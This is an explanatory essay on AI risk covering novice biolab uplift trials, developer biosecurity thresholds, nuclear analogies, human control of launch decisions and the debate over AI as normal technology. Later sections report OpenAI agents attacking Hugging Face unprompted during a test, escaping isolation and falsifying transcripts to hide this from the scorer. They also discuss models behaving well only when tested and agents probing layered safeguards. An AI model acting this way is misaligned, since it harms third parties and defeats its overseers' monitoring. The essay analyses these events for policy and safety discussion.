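A trial can miss a real effect if too few people succeed. Suppose AI doubled the completion rate from 6.6% to 13.2%. A trial of this size would then average about five completions in the internet group and ten in the AI group. But if five people in the internet group finish, at least 13 in the AI group must finish for the difference to be significant under the test that Hong and colleagues used. Results vary by chance, so some trials would find a significant difference, but only about three in ten.

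Hong and colleagues acknowledge the problem. They estimate that their trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of completion, which would raise the completion rate from 6.6% to about 12.4%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Their method evidently gives slightly higher chances than the calculation above. They had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which would have made a difference much easier to detect, but the tasks were harder than they expected.

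The observed ratio of success rates was 0.79, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the success rate to about a quarter of what it would have been, or raised it to more than two and a half times that level.

The researchers later combined all five tasks in one statistical model, which allowed for differences in the tasks' difficulty and the participants' ability. They estimated that AI made success on a typical task of this kind about 1.4 times as likely (95% interval 0.74 to 2.62), with an 85.5% probability that it helped at all. This estimate is weaker evidence than a result planned in advance, because the researchers chose the analysis after seeing that few people had finished. It is still the best single summary of the trial, and it makes a small benefit likely and a very large one unlikely, at least for novices using the models of mid-2025.

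Before the results came out, experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, overestimating both rates and the help from AI. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, they also thought a fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial would go with a doubled chance of a human-caused outbreak. So even people who take the danger seriously don't expect the risk to rise in proportion to laboratory success.

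### Wrong advice or unskilled hands?

The trial's disappointing results for AI could be due to novices' lack of manual skill or to bad advice from the models. Better models would help only a little with the first problem but could help a lot with the second.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), from SecureBio and RAND, examined the participants' notebooks and conversations with the models for an answer. They concentrated on the DNA task, which began with a problem that needed no manual skill. Participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a collection and a suitable method for joining them.

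According to the notebooks, 27 of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials used the wrong pieces in their last attempt, and four more used the wrong method. That left 29 who could have succeeded. Twelve did, so the success rate for the hands-on part was up to 41%. The original study had counted 56 people as having asked for the right materials, though many had requested several pieces, only some of them correct. That count gave a success rate of 21% (12 out of 56) and made most of the failures seem to have happened at the bench.

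If all 60 had made the right choices and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 people would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, since the people who chose correctly may also have been more careful in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that those who chose the wrong pieces might have failed later anyway. Even so, their analysis weakens the common view that the trial proved hands-on skill was the obstacle. They also report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes and respond better to badly worded questions.

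### Can a written test predict laboratory success?

Hong and colleagues found a large gap between scores on written tests and practical results, and suggest several reasons for it. Experts write the test questions, using the right technical terms and including the relevant details. A beginner may not know which details matter, or notice that an answer is wrong. In the trial, 40% of people with access to AI never uploaded an image, although many laboratory problems are easiest to see in a photograph.

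To find out whether a test predicts laboratory success, researchers would have to give different groups models with different scores and compare the groups' results. Nobody seems to have done this. Hong and colleagues let participants choose among several models of roughly the same generation, so their trial can't show how much a rise from 44% to 60% on the Virology Capabilities Test would matter in the laboratory. A high score probably helps, since wrong advice held many people back, but nobody can yet estimate by how much.

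The written tests also assume that a person does the physical work, and that is beginning to change. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests agents on tasks that combine biology with programming, and the leading models match or exceed experts on it. As a check, the researchers had an OpenAI model write instructions for a liquid-handling robot, and the robot assembled DNA. This was one success at one step, on equipment people had already set up, but it shows that a model can sometimes get around a novice's lack of manual skill instead of having to teach that skill.

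In another experiment, OpenAI and the biosecurity company Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 improve a harmless laboratory procedure. Over several rounds, the model proposed changes, received the results and proposed more. A model that learns from real experiments can do more than repeat what it has read, though a well-equipped laboratory still has to do the experiments properly.

### Evidence from 2026 models

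No laboratory trial comparable to Hong and colleagues' seems to have tested novices with 2026 models. The newer evidence comes mostly from developers and mostly involves written work. Human trials were already rare in 2025. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) examined seven companies and credited only Anthropic with one. Anthropic had given groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials found notable uplift and contributed to its decision to use stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4.

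Anthropic later ran a written virology trial with Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report, the control group averaged 0.27 of the available marks, and the highest average was 0.68, with Mythos Preview working as an agent. But people using Mythos Preview still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for people using the older Claude Opus 4.6. If a critical failure means a plan would not work, most of these plans would have failed.

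In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which working scientists had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the company banned their accounts but could not say that they intended harm. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic blocks weapons work queries on Claude AI from China, Russia users*, Anthropic considers its older models too weak to have meaningfully helped a skilled user with dangerous research, but no longer says this of its newer ones. The cases have no comparison group, so they can't show how much Claude helped, but they involve trained scientists, whom the published laboratory trials have not studied.

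### Biological design tools

The evidence on biological design tools is also mixed. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* describes work by Stanford University and the Arc Institute in which AI models designed complete genomes for new viruses that infect bacteria. Sixteen of the designs worked, killing their target, *E. coli*. This answers the objection that such designs never work outside a computer. However, these viruses attack bacteria, and skilled scientists built and tested them.

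*AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biological risks, found less dramatic progress elsewhere. Experts described the period as one of refinement rather than fundamental change. Models still did badly on cases unlike their training data, particularly when predicting the effects of mutations in viruses. This seriously limits anyone who wants to design a new pathogen, because a truly new pathogen is unlike the known ones.

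Agents may make biological design tools easier to use. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues, 2026) studied whether agents can choose and run these tools, and recommended targeted tests of agents' design ability. Anthropic evaluated Claude Opus 4.6 with a SecureBio test in which models must design DNA sequences that assemble correctly and get past DNA suppliers' checks. Transformer reports that every model could meet one requirement or the other, but none could reliably meet both.

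### What the developers conclude

Developers have become less confident that their models are safe in this respect. Transformer reports that in December 2025 OpenAI described GPT-5.2 as "on the cusp" of being able to help novices cause severe biological harm. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two months later, it said it was not sure how uplift in an evaluation translates into uplift in the real world.

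Anthropic uses two thresholds. A model reaches the lower one, for known chemical and biological weapons, if it could significantly help people with a basic technical background make, obtain and use them. Anthropic already treats several Claude models, including Claude Mythos 5.1, as having this ability, according to MCNAIR, which published an outside review of Anthropic's assessment in September 2026. A model reaches the higher threshold, for novel weapons, if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop them or greatly speed up their work. Anthropic has judged that its models do not reach this threshold.

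Anthropic can't run an experiment in which novices try to make a weapon with a model's help, so it treats a model as over the lower threshold and applies the safeguards when its tests can no longer rule out that a novice could succeed. That doesn't show that a novice could. Anthropic is also cautious in how it describes individual models. In its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, which is weaker than the Mythos models, it called the uplift for people who otherwise couldn't develop such weapons "limited", and added that it was uncertain.

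In Cremieux's *Anthropic, please don’t ruin bio for everyone*, an anonymous biologist accuses Anthropic of exaggerating, arguing that it makes strong claims about biological risk with little public evidence that it understands biology. The post also criticizes Claude Fable 5's safeguards for blocking questions about personal health and undergraduate coursework. The complaint about evidence is partly fair, because outsiders can't repeat most of the tests. But the secrecy makes it just as hard to show that Anthropic exaggerates, and publishing the full details could help people who want to cause harm.

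Outsiders have checked some of this, but not the central claim. MCNAIR was able to review Anthropic's reasoning about novel weapons. It noted that, as far as it knew, the company's newest automatic test for the novel-weapons threshold dated from May 2026, before Mythos 5.1 existed. The date matters because models soon become too capable for older tests to measure. Anthropic also sets the thresholds itself, and its *Risk Report* (2026) records that it updated the one for novel weapons in August.

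A company's safeguards also cover only its own models. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads RAND's research on AI and biotechnology, describes her team's tests of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The team found them comparable to the leading commercial models, and their safeguards cheap and easy to remove. She says it is very hard to test how much a model would add to the risk along the whole path to an attack.

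## Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons

People ask whether governments should treat AI as they treat nuclear technology, partly because nobody can take back an open-weight model once a company has published it. Some use the comparison to warn that AI could kill as many people as a nuclear war. Sceptics of the bioweapons risk use it to argue that the danger is overstated, since physicists have known for decades how to design an atomic bomb and no private group has built one. Others reject the comparison because AI, like electricity, is useful for almost everything.

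### The comparison as a warning

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority", along with dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of prominent people signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The sentence ranks problems by importance. It doesn't claim that AI works like a bomb or needs the same treaties, so differences between chips and warheads don't refute it. A better objection is that other problems are more pressing. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) argues that policymakers should spend most of their time on more urgent harms from AI, because there was "not a shred of evidence" that agents were close to doing AI research even as well as an ordinary human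 technician. A year later, Claude Opus 4.8 could handle the engineering side of AI research, although its research papers were poor. The more urgent harms may still deserve priority, but that view needs a newer argument.

Dario Amodei made a more specific comparison at Davos in January 2026, when the US government was preparing to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to China. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026), he said selling the chips was "a bit like selling nuclear weapons to North Korea". To explain why, according to The American Bazaar, he asked people to imagine 100 million people smarter than any Nobel prize winner, all working in a data centre under one country's control.

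The comparison is exaggerated. Selling chips is closer to selling equipment for enriching uranium, which the buyer could use for power stations or bombs. China also has capable models, so more chips would add to an ability it already has, whereas a country's first bomb changes its strategic position at once. But Amodei's main point doesn't depend on these details. If enough chips could give a government a workforce like the one he describes, selling them would be a serious decision even though they aren't weapons. Sceptics dispute that chips could do this, and an analogy can't settle that disagreement.

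The warning can also encourage the race it is meant to prevent. A government that believes AI will be as decisive as the bomb was may conclude that it must develop it first. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop AGI. Croucher (2026), in *Nvidia's China saga shows why America should sprint on AI*, likewise concludes that it is time for America to accelerate.

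Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think this is a mistake. The United States might lose the race to China, the race might start a war, or both countries might lose control of what they build. They add that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles", so each side could badly misjudge the other's strength. They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence now, but fear that American talk of a race could persuade it to start.

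### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1964 the laboratory at Livermore, California, which designs American nuclear weapons, tried to find out whether a few capable people could design a bomb without secret information. Four countries had tested nuclear weapons by then, and the laboratory wanted to know how easily another, the "Nth country", could build one.

Two physicists, David Dobson and Robert Selden, did most of the work. Both had recently finished their doctorates and knew little about weapons. They relied on published books and papers. When they wanted to test something, they described the test in writing, and experienced weapons designers worked out the result and sent it back. The pair chose the harder of the two known types of bomb because they wanted more of a challenge. By 1967, after about three person-years of work, they had a design that the laboratory considered credible. They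 later said they had been told that it would have exploded with about the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

As far as anyone knows, no private group has built a nuclear weapon since. Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both showed an interest in nuclear weapons or materials in the 1990s, without success. The usual explanation is that fissile material, meaning highly enriched uranium or plutonium, is very hard to get. Only 0.7% of natural uranium is the isotope that a bomb needs, and separating enough of it takes an industrial plant of a kind that few countries have. Sceptics draw a general lesson:

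1. Competent physicists have long been able to design a bomb from published information.
2. No private group has built one, because fissile material is scarce.
3. So dangerous information does little harm without scarce physical means.
4. A language model supplies only information, so it adds little to the danger.

The history supports the first two premises well, but the general lesson is too broad, because the experiment tested only design information. Information about how to produce the scarce material has been very dangerous. In the 1970s the Pakistani metallurgist A. Q. Khan took designs for uranium centrifuges from the Netherlands, and they helped Pakistan build its bomb. His network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan's career shows that information can help governments with money and factories produce the scarce material, but it doesn't show that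 a small group could have done the same.

Experts also told Dobson and Selden how their imagined tests would turn out, which the two men could not have learned from a library. A model that could reliably predict the results of experiments would give its users a similar advantage. Even so, Dobson and Selden could not have built a bomb without plutonium. The lesson therefore applies to another weapon only if it also requires something scarce that governments can guard.

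### Bombs, pathogens and models compared

| Feature | Nuclear weapon | Pathogen | AI model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce input | Highly enriched uranium or plutonium | Nothing comparable | Advanced chips, mainly for training |
| Visibility of production | High: large, distinctive plants | Low: looks like ordinary research | Mixed: data centres are visible, but their work isn't |
| Ease of copying | Hard: each weapon needs new material | Much easier, for people with the skill | Very easy: a model is a file |
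| Self-replication | None | Yes, in its hosts | Agents can start other agents if they have the access |
| Civilian use | None for the weapon, but reactors use related technology | Medical research and vaccines | Almost every kind of office work, and much else |
| Need for a human to act | Yes, under most governments' stated policy | To release it, but not for its later spread | To start it, but not for each later step |

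Unlike enriched uranium, a pathogen multiplies. If every infected person infects two others, one case leads to 1,024 new cases in the tenth round of infection. Biological work is also easier to hide. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly ran an enormous programme for well over a decade. The Nth Country Experiment therefore provides little reassurance about pathogens, and sceptics have to rely on the other obstacles to making bioweapons, mainly the need for practical skill.

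The comparison is weaker still for trained models. A model with a trillion adjustable numbers, each stored in one byte, takes up a terabyte, which can be copied over a one-gigabit-per-second connection in a little over two hours. According to Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang’s five-page statement sheds light on Nvidia’s next steps*, anyone willing to rent the computing power can download leading Chinese open-weight models, such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, with their safeguards removed. In a cyberattack, the "information" a model produces may itself be the weapon, since a working program needs no further material.

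Chips are a partial bottleneck because training a leading model takes far more of them than using a finished one. A government that restricts chips may slow a rival's next model, but this does not stop people from using models they have already downloaded.

Chips are also harder to guard than plutonium, and a buyer can use them from another country. Croucher describes Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that rents Nvidia-powered computing to Chinese customers. Investigators have looked into whether its chips reached China, and Megaspeed denies that they did. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened its rules, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese organisations rent computing power.

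Four days later Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and that it was probably many years behind (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If he is right about the gap, chips are a bottleneck for now. But China's few orders may also mean that it depends less on American suppliers than the policy assumes.

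Better algorithms also weaken the chip bottleneck. Suppose that training some dangerous model takes 100,000 chips today. If algorithms become three times as efficient every year, a common estimate, 1,000 of the same chips will be enough after about four years. This would take about 11 years at the lowest published estimate (a 1.5-fold gain each year) and two years at the highest (a tenfold gain). Engineers can improve a bomb's design, but they can't keep reducing the uranium it needs in the same way, because physics sets a minimum.

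AI looks worse than nuclear weapons in one respect, shown in the last row of the table. A warhead in storage does nothing, but OpenAI's agents, when given a test to pass, attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to.

### "Everyone needs AI"

Jensen Huang, who ran the chipmaker Nvidia until he resigned in November 2026, rejected the nuclear comparison. In Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang says comparing GPUs to atomic bombs is stupid*, he says that a billion people have Nvidia's graphics chips (GPUs) and that he recommends them to his own children, "but I don't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". TweakTown's *NVIDIA CEO on sovereign AI for countries* quotes him as saying "no one needs atomic bombs, everyone needs AI".

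Huang is right that a product with a billion peaceful users isn't a weapon in the way a warhead is, but that doesn't mean governments should leave it alone. Nuclear reactors supply cities with electricity, and international inspectors still track their fuel. Quantity also matters, since 100,000 advanced chips in one building might raise national security questions that a graphics card in a teenager's bedroom doesn't.

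Huang has since accepted part of this. Business Today's *US chip restrictions could strengthen Huawei* reports that in December 2026 he agreed that some sales should be forbidden and that "national security must set the boundaries", but disputed where those boundaries should be. He argued that keeping American suppliers out of China gives companies such as Huawei a protected home market, where they can grow and later compete with American technology around the world. This is a much better argument than the one about his children. He had an obvious commercial interest in making it, but his prediction about Huawei could still prove correct.

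Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor have a more careful version of the denial, and they don't regard themselves as sceptics about AI's importance. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they want people to treat AI "like we treat other powerful general-purpose technologies", such as electricity, and say they aren't sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones. They argue that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it, not when developers build it, so companies, regulators and users have many chances to step in even if the models improve quickly.

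The attack on Hugging Face is a problem for this argument because it happened during an internal test at OpenAI. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that OpenAI had in effect deployed the agents by giving them tools and a network. That seems reasonable, but it would mean that deployment begins inside the laboratory and that controls must begin there too.

### Who would let a model control a launch?

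Noah Smith, in a 2023 post on Noahpinion, called it "remarkably dumb" to let a chatbot decide whether to fire nuclear weapons. No government is known to have planned this. But leaders can have a reason to automate part of the decision, because an enemy's first strike might kill everyone with the authority to respond.

In the mid-1980s the Soviet Union put into service a system known as Perimeter, or the "dead hand". If it detected nuclear explosions and lost contact with the leadership, the power to retaliate passed to a small crew in a bunker. By most accounts, Soviet planners had considered a fully automatic version and decided against it. Rendall and colleagues treat Perimeter as a precedent for automating launch decisions, and they suspect that automation might appeal most to weaker states that are losing ground. A 2022 North Korean law calls for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately"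 if an attack endangers the country's nuclear command, although it doesn't say that a computer would launch it. Neither case involves a language model, but they make it hard to be sure that no government would ever be reckless enough to automate launch decisions.

Most nuclear powers have promised to keep people in charge. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements from seven of them. According to an American definition from 2012, a human is "in the loop" if the weapon can't engage a target until a person has selected that target and authorised the attack. A human "on the loop" can stop the weapon but doesn't have to authorise its attacks.

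Promises to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons differ in scope. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France undertook to keep human control over all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons, and the Trump administration repeated both verbs in May 2026. The version Congress passed for the 2025 financial year requires human action only in executing the president's decisions. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The word "informing" would cover a system that analyses radar data and recommends a response, but the versions from Congress and from Biden and Xi might not.

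Russia has said that human judgment plays a decisive role in its nuclear forces. It also opposes terms such as "meaningful human control" in international agreements, because international law doesn't define them. China wants people to bear "the ultimate responsibility". India has promised that nuclear decisions will stay under human control, and Pakistan supports the principle. The association's list doesn't include Israel or North Korea.

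Donald Trump and Xi went beyond nuclear weapons when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Bessent said they had agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". In the vaguer Chinese account, relayed in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to keep AI under human control. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would check compliance. They also haven't defined a "major" operation. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) had already found that states lacked a shared understanding of terms such as "human control".

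In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but insufficient, because an officer who approves a machine's recommendation within five seconds is "involved" but may not be exercising much judgment. He fears that AI will leave commanders less time to think and omit the most sensible option from those it presents. People under stress also tend to trust a machine's analysis over their own, even though AI systems often sound confident when they are wrong.

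A calculation shows why this kind of trust is dangerous. Suppose that a warning system makes one assessment a day. It detects 99% of real attacks and gives a false alarm only once in 10,000 peaceful days. If the chance of a real attack on a given day is one in a million, then:

P(attack | alarm) = (0.99 × 0.000001) / (0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.0001) ≈ 1%

About 99 alarms in 100 would be false, even though the system is very accurate. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system indicated that American missiles were on their way. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm, partly because a real first strike was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. An AI system might have reached the same conclusion, or it might have accepted the alarm and produced a persuasive explanation of why the Americans would fire only five.

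Experiments provide some evidence of how language models behave as advisers. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models play the leaders of invented countries. All five tended to escalate conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and on rare occasions some used nuclear weapons. Those models are now old, and a simulation with no lives at stake is a poor guide to a real crisis. Rendall and colleagues also accept that AI could lead to more rational decisions. But bad advice in a crisis could do great harm even if only people could launch nuclear weapons.

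Smith proposed making command systems robust against human error and madness instead of slowing AI. Several of Kimball's proposals would make command systems robust in this way. He wants automatic "firebreaks" that block AI-enabled actions leading towards nuclear escalation, regular reports on how armed forces use AI in nuclear operations, and independent audits. He also wants governments to give up plans for prompt retaliation, which would give a president more time to doubt an alarm, whether or not AI produced it.

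### Limiting the spread or building resilience

People who take the nuclear comparison seriously often want to limit who can obtain the most capable models and the chips used to train them. Some want an international monopoly on advanced AI research. They cite as a precedent the Acheson–Lilienthal report of 1946, which proposed that an international body should own the world's dangerous nuclear facilities. The United States took a modified version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations, where it failed because of Soviet opposition.

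The best evidence for limits on AI is that the later, less ambitious nuclear controls have worked better than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but today nine do. Inspections and export controls explain part of this, as do alliances and a lack of interest. Even imperfect limits can be useful, because delaying a dangerous ability by three years gives defenders three more years to prepare. Nobody can recall a published model, so a government that waits for proof of danger may act too late.

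An agreement on AI would be difficult to verify because inspectors can find a large data centre but can't tell from outside whether its chips are training a new model or running an existing one for customers. Rendall and colleagues doubt that states would accept the monitoring it would require. They add that, even with an agreement, better algorithms will probably let people develop superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run.

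Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning that institutions can absorb harm and adapt to dangers they didn't foresee. Their best argument is that people have been bad at predicting AI's effects on society. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, forecast the next five years of the technology with what they call eerie accuracy, but he got most of its social effects wrong. Many people expected AI to manipulate elections, which in Narayanan and Kapoor's view has not happened, and few expected chatbots to feed their users' delusions. Limits on AI have to target a danger that somebody has foreseen, whereas a hospital that can work without its computers is safer whether the disruption comes from an AI agent, a criminal gang or a careless employee. In their original essay, they also argued that restricting AI to a few companies creates single points of failure,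 so that one flaw or theft could affect everyone.

Resilience has a weakness too, because people have to build it before the harm arrives. A software company can sometimes fix a flaw within hours, which protects every customer who installs the update. But new vaccines take months at best, and people would die in the meantime.

Helen Toner, who studies AI policy at Georgetown University, tries to combine the two approaches in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025). She accepts that dangerous abilities will spread, but points out that they usually appear first in a few very expensive models, which gives society time to prepare before cheap versions arrive. On this view, limits on chips and models are worthwhile if they lengthen that period and governments use it. The case for limits is strongest for help with pathogens, where defences are slow and a single failure could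 spread around the world. It is much weaker for abilities that open-weight models already have, because it is too late to limit those.

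## The argument that institutions and slow adoption will contain AI

Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience to limits on AI partly because they think society already does a lot to slow the spread of new technology. Hospitals and banks take years to adopt a new tool, which gives people time to test, restrict or reject it. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, gives this argument in full. They expect AI to matter about as much as electricity did, but over decades, and they think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or scientific breakthroughs.

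### Four stages with different speeds

The essay divides the path from a new idea to its effects on society into four stages. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides based on the essay, Narayanan uses programming to illustrate these stages.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of a method | Language models | Computing power, and researchers' habit of crowding around popular ideas |
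| Products | A code editor with built-in AI | Unreliable results, and the cost of learning from real mistakes |
| Early use | People making simple apps for themselves | Old habits, and the time it takes to learn what a tool does badly |
| Wide adoption | Software tailored to each user | Laws, and the way organisations divide up work |

Electricity was slow in the last stage. It had little effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little until they rearranged their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers.

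Safety requirements slow adoption further where mistakes can do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor reviewed about 50 uses of software that predicts what will happen to individuals, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, and found that most still relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old. A more complex tool, made by the company Epic to predict sepsis, shows why people are cautious. It did well in the company's tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and gave doctors many false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so its test results partly reflected what doctors already knew.

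Self-driving cars are another example. The program AlphaZero taught itself superhuman chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because a mistake on the road can kill somebody. The main published reply is the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, by Scott Alexander and others who wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. It points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months of irregular practice, so the long delay may only reflect how much data today's systems need, and that amount could fall.

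But even a car that learned to drive in a day would need years of testing to show that it was safe. American drivers have roughly one fatal crash per 100 million miles. To be 95% confident that a car is at least that safe, a company would need about 300 million miles without a fatal crash, since a car as dangerous as a human driver would get that far only 5% of the time (e⁻³ ≈ 0.05). A thousand cars that each drive 100,000 miles a year would need three years. Greater intelligence doesn't shorten this test, though a government or company can choose to skip it.

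### How fast people are adopting AI

Alexander and his colleagues think Narayanan and Kapoor studied the most cautious users, when the boldest ones determine how fast AI spreads. A hospital has to buy a sepsis tool, connect it to its records and train its staff, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. Alexander and his colleagues cite surveys in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, 62% of programmers used AI to write code, and the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year. Embarrassing failures don't seem to put people off for long. In July 2025 an update led Grok, the chatbot on X, to call itself "MechaHitler". It went offline briefly, then millions of people went back to asking it factual questions.

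Narayanan and Kapoor answer in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that "deployment is not diffusion". A company can give a new feature to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but diffusion depends on how many of them use it, for how long and for what. An American Medical Association survey found that most doctors use AI, but this included software that types up dictated notes. Only about 12% had asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. That is hard to reconcile with the 76% in the other survey, from about the same time. The two surveys probably asked different questions or reached different kinds of doctors, so neither reliably shows how far medicine depends on AI.

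Time spent using AI is a better measure of adoption than the number of users. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. But the use of reasoning models rose dramatically when OpenAI released GPT-5 and the software began choosing the model automatically. This weakens the argument for slow adoption, because some of what looks like human habit is the result of an awkward menu, which a developer can remove.

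Adoption still looks gradual in more recent figures. In US Census Bureau surveys, the share of firms using AI rose from about 18% to about 22% in eight months. At that pace, it would take more than four and a half years to reach half of all firms. Firms that use AI may also use it very little. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Vinsel (2026) told a meeting of historians in November that people are taking up generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

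The AI Futures Project argues that averages like these measure the wrong thing, because a few users (AI companies, governments and armed forces) matter far more than the rest. It says one conversation with a chatbot could shape a national policy. As a possible example, it cites press reports that the Trump administration may have used AI to set its 2025 tariffs, which the government denies. The objection is a good one, though the example is unproven. It also points to a gap in the original essay, which leaves out military AI on the grounds that it involves secret capabilities and needs a separate analysis.

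### Many kinds of control

In the second half of their argument, Narayanan and Kapoor think the debate about control concentrates too much on aligning the model, so that it makes safe decisions by itself, and on having a person approve everything it does. Someone who has to approve thousands of actions a day will soon stop reading them, and a company that insists on careful approval may lose business to a less careful rival.

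Most of the methods they recommend lie between those extremes and come from ordinary engineering. Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its bills. It could:

- limit the agent's permissions, so that it can pay only approved suppliers;
- monitor payments and alert a manager to unusual ones;
- install a circuit breaker that stops all payments once the day's total passes a limit;
- hold each payment for a day so that somebody can cancel it;
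- add a fail-safe that blocks payments if the monitoring breaks down;
- have outsiders audit the whole arrangement before it starts and every few months afterwards.

People can use these measures without knowing the model's goals. Stock exchanges adopted similar circuit breakers after the Flash Crash of 2010, to which automated trading is thought to have contributed.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that alignment can prevent deliberate misuse. To trick an employee into giving up a password, a criminal might have a model summarise the employee's public posts and then write a friendly email. Each request looks innocent, and nothing in it shows whether the email is for marketing or fraud. They would therefore defend mainly where the attack arrives, with email filters, browser protections and staff training. This is persuasive about fraud, because whether a request is harmful depends on its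 context. They would fight bioweapons in a similar way, by restricting access to dangerous materials and screening for dangerous genetic sequences. But a model's refusals can help more here, because a request for help in making a bioweapon is suspicious in almost any context, and in early 2026 American law still didn't require DNA suppliers to check their orders.

They expect that a system pursuing an unintended goal will fail long before it has much power. A robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop "as quickly as possible" might run red lights or steal the paperclips, and its owners would switch it off and redesign it. Organisations give a system important work only after it has done well at less important work.

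This works if a system behaves in large jobs as it did in small ones. A system that recognised when it was being tested might behave well until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor call such deception "a mere engineering problem", and note that developers can examine a model's internal workings, which investigators can't do with a suspected spy. But an engineering problem can still be unsolved. In the July attack on Hugging Face, some of OpenAI's agents falsified parts of their transcripts to hide what they were doing from the scorer.

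The argument also relies on having several defences at once. If four independent safeguards each stop 90% of dangerous actions, only one dangerous action in 10,000 gets past them all. But if a single mistake disables all four 1% of the time, for example because they run on the same server, about one in 100 gets through, roughly a hundred times as many. An agent that actively looks for such a weakness would raise that share further.

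The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is close to human ability, and that they gain time. For much more capable AI, it borrows a joke from the computer scientist James Mickens, who divides attackers into Mossad (the Israeli intelligence service) and everyone else. A good password stops everyone else, but Mossad will get your data whatever you do. Intelligence agencies have excellent computer security and still worry about whether their own staff are loyal, which is the human version of alignment. The comparison shows why alignment would matter for a system that could defeat any safeguard, but the claim that such a system is coming depends on the AI Futures Project's forecasts of self-improvement.

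### Harm that doesn't wait for adoption

Avcioglu (2026), in *OpenAI calls Hugging Face cyber breach ‘warning shot’ over autonomous AI agents*, reports that the main model involved in the breach was a research model that OpenAI used only internally. Customers could not adopt it, so slow adoption by hospitals and banks did not protect Hugging Face. A product passes through four stages before it changes an industry, but a model with tools and internet access can do damage during the first stage.

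However, the attack supports what Narayanan and Kapoor say about control. OpenAI responded by promising stricter network restrictions, better-isolated tests, stronger access controls and more monitoring. Narayanan and Kapoor list all of these measures, and none depends on giving the model better aims. But OpenAI already had some of these controls. Its agents got past the isolation, and nobody had turned on the programs that check models' reasoning.

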